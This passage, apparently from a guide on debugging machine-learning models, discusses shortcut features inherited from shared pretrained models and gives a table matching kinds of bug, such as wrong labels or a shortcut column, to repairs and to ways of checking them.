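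Many developers now fit a small classifier to the activations of a large pretrained model instead of training their own features. A fault in the pretrained model can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), used explanations based on layer-wise relevance propagation to examine models trained without labels, including models of this kind, and found widespread Clever Hans behaviour. Bender and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on CFKD, cite studies of large pathology models that encode differences between scanners and laboratories, which makes diagnoses less accurate.

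A developer who can't change a shared model can repair the classifier built on top of it. The freight-car classifier that relied on rail tracks was a linear layer on a frozen pretrained model, and Bender and colleagues corrected it without changing that model. But another team's classifier built on the same features could have the same fault.

The owner of the shared model could instead project the shortcut's direction out of its features once for everyone. This makes sense for scanner differences, which hardly any diagnosis should depend on, but would be a mistake for image backgrounds, which are a core feature in some tasks. Retraining the shared model is worthwhile mainly when many classifiers have the same fault and the projection also removes something they need.

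### Choosing a repair

The table applies when someone has already found or suspects the bug. For a neural network with a known shortcut and some balanced data, last-layer retraining is a sensible first attempt. It takes minutes, and a good result shows that the features were sound.

| Bug | Data | Access to the model | Labels or knowledge needed | Repair | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
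| Wrong training labels | Any | Training data, retraining | Someone who can correct labels | Review examples in order of self-influence, correct them, retrain | Accuracy on held-out examples with verified labels |
| Fault in the input at prediction time | Mostly tables | None | True outcomes | Fix the data pipeline | Each feature's share of the loss over time |
| Wrong effect of a column or word | Tables, text | Readable parameters | Expert judgement | Edit the curve or weight, together with correlated ones | Accuracy for the affected cases, and on data from another source |
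| Shortcut column in a tree model | Tables | Training data, retraining | Group labels | Reweight the rows, or drop the column and its close substitutes | Accuracy in each group |
| Known shortcut, every group present | Images, text | Last layer | Group labels on held-out data | Last-layer retraining | Accuracy in each group on further examples |
| Known shortcut in a visible place, few exceptions | Images | Fine-tuning | Masks or yes-or-no answers | Penalise attribution to the shortcut | Add and remove the shortcut and compare predictions |
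| Known shortcut without a location, such as a tint | Images | Activations, fine-tuning | Concept labels | RR-ClArC | Vary the tint in steps, and test images without it |
| Irrelevant concept in a language model's features | Text | Activations, sparse autoencoder | Someone who can judge the features | SHIFT, then refit the classifier | Change the concept in the text and keep the rest |
| Unnamed shortcut or empty group | Images | Gradients, fine-tuning, image generator | Expert who knows the classes | CFKD | New counterfactuals and some real exceptions |
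| Core feature missing from the activations | Images, text | Full retraining | New examples, preferably with group labels | Retrain on balanced data or with Group DRO | Refit the last layer and measure the worst group |
| Several shortcuts | Any | Retraining, or the last layer if the features are sound | Labels for each known shortcut | Balance all of them together | Accuracy for each combination, then new explanations |
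| Shortcut inherited from a shared model | Images, text | Classifier on top | Group labels for the task | Correct the classifier and tell the model's owner | Repeat the test for every classifier that uses the features |
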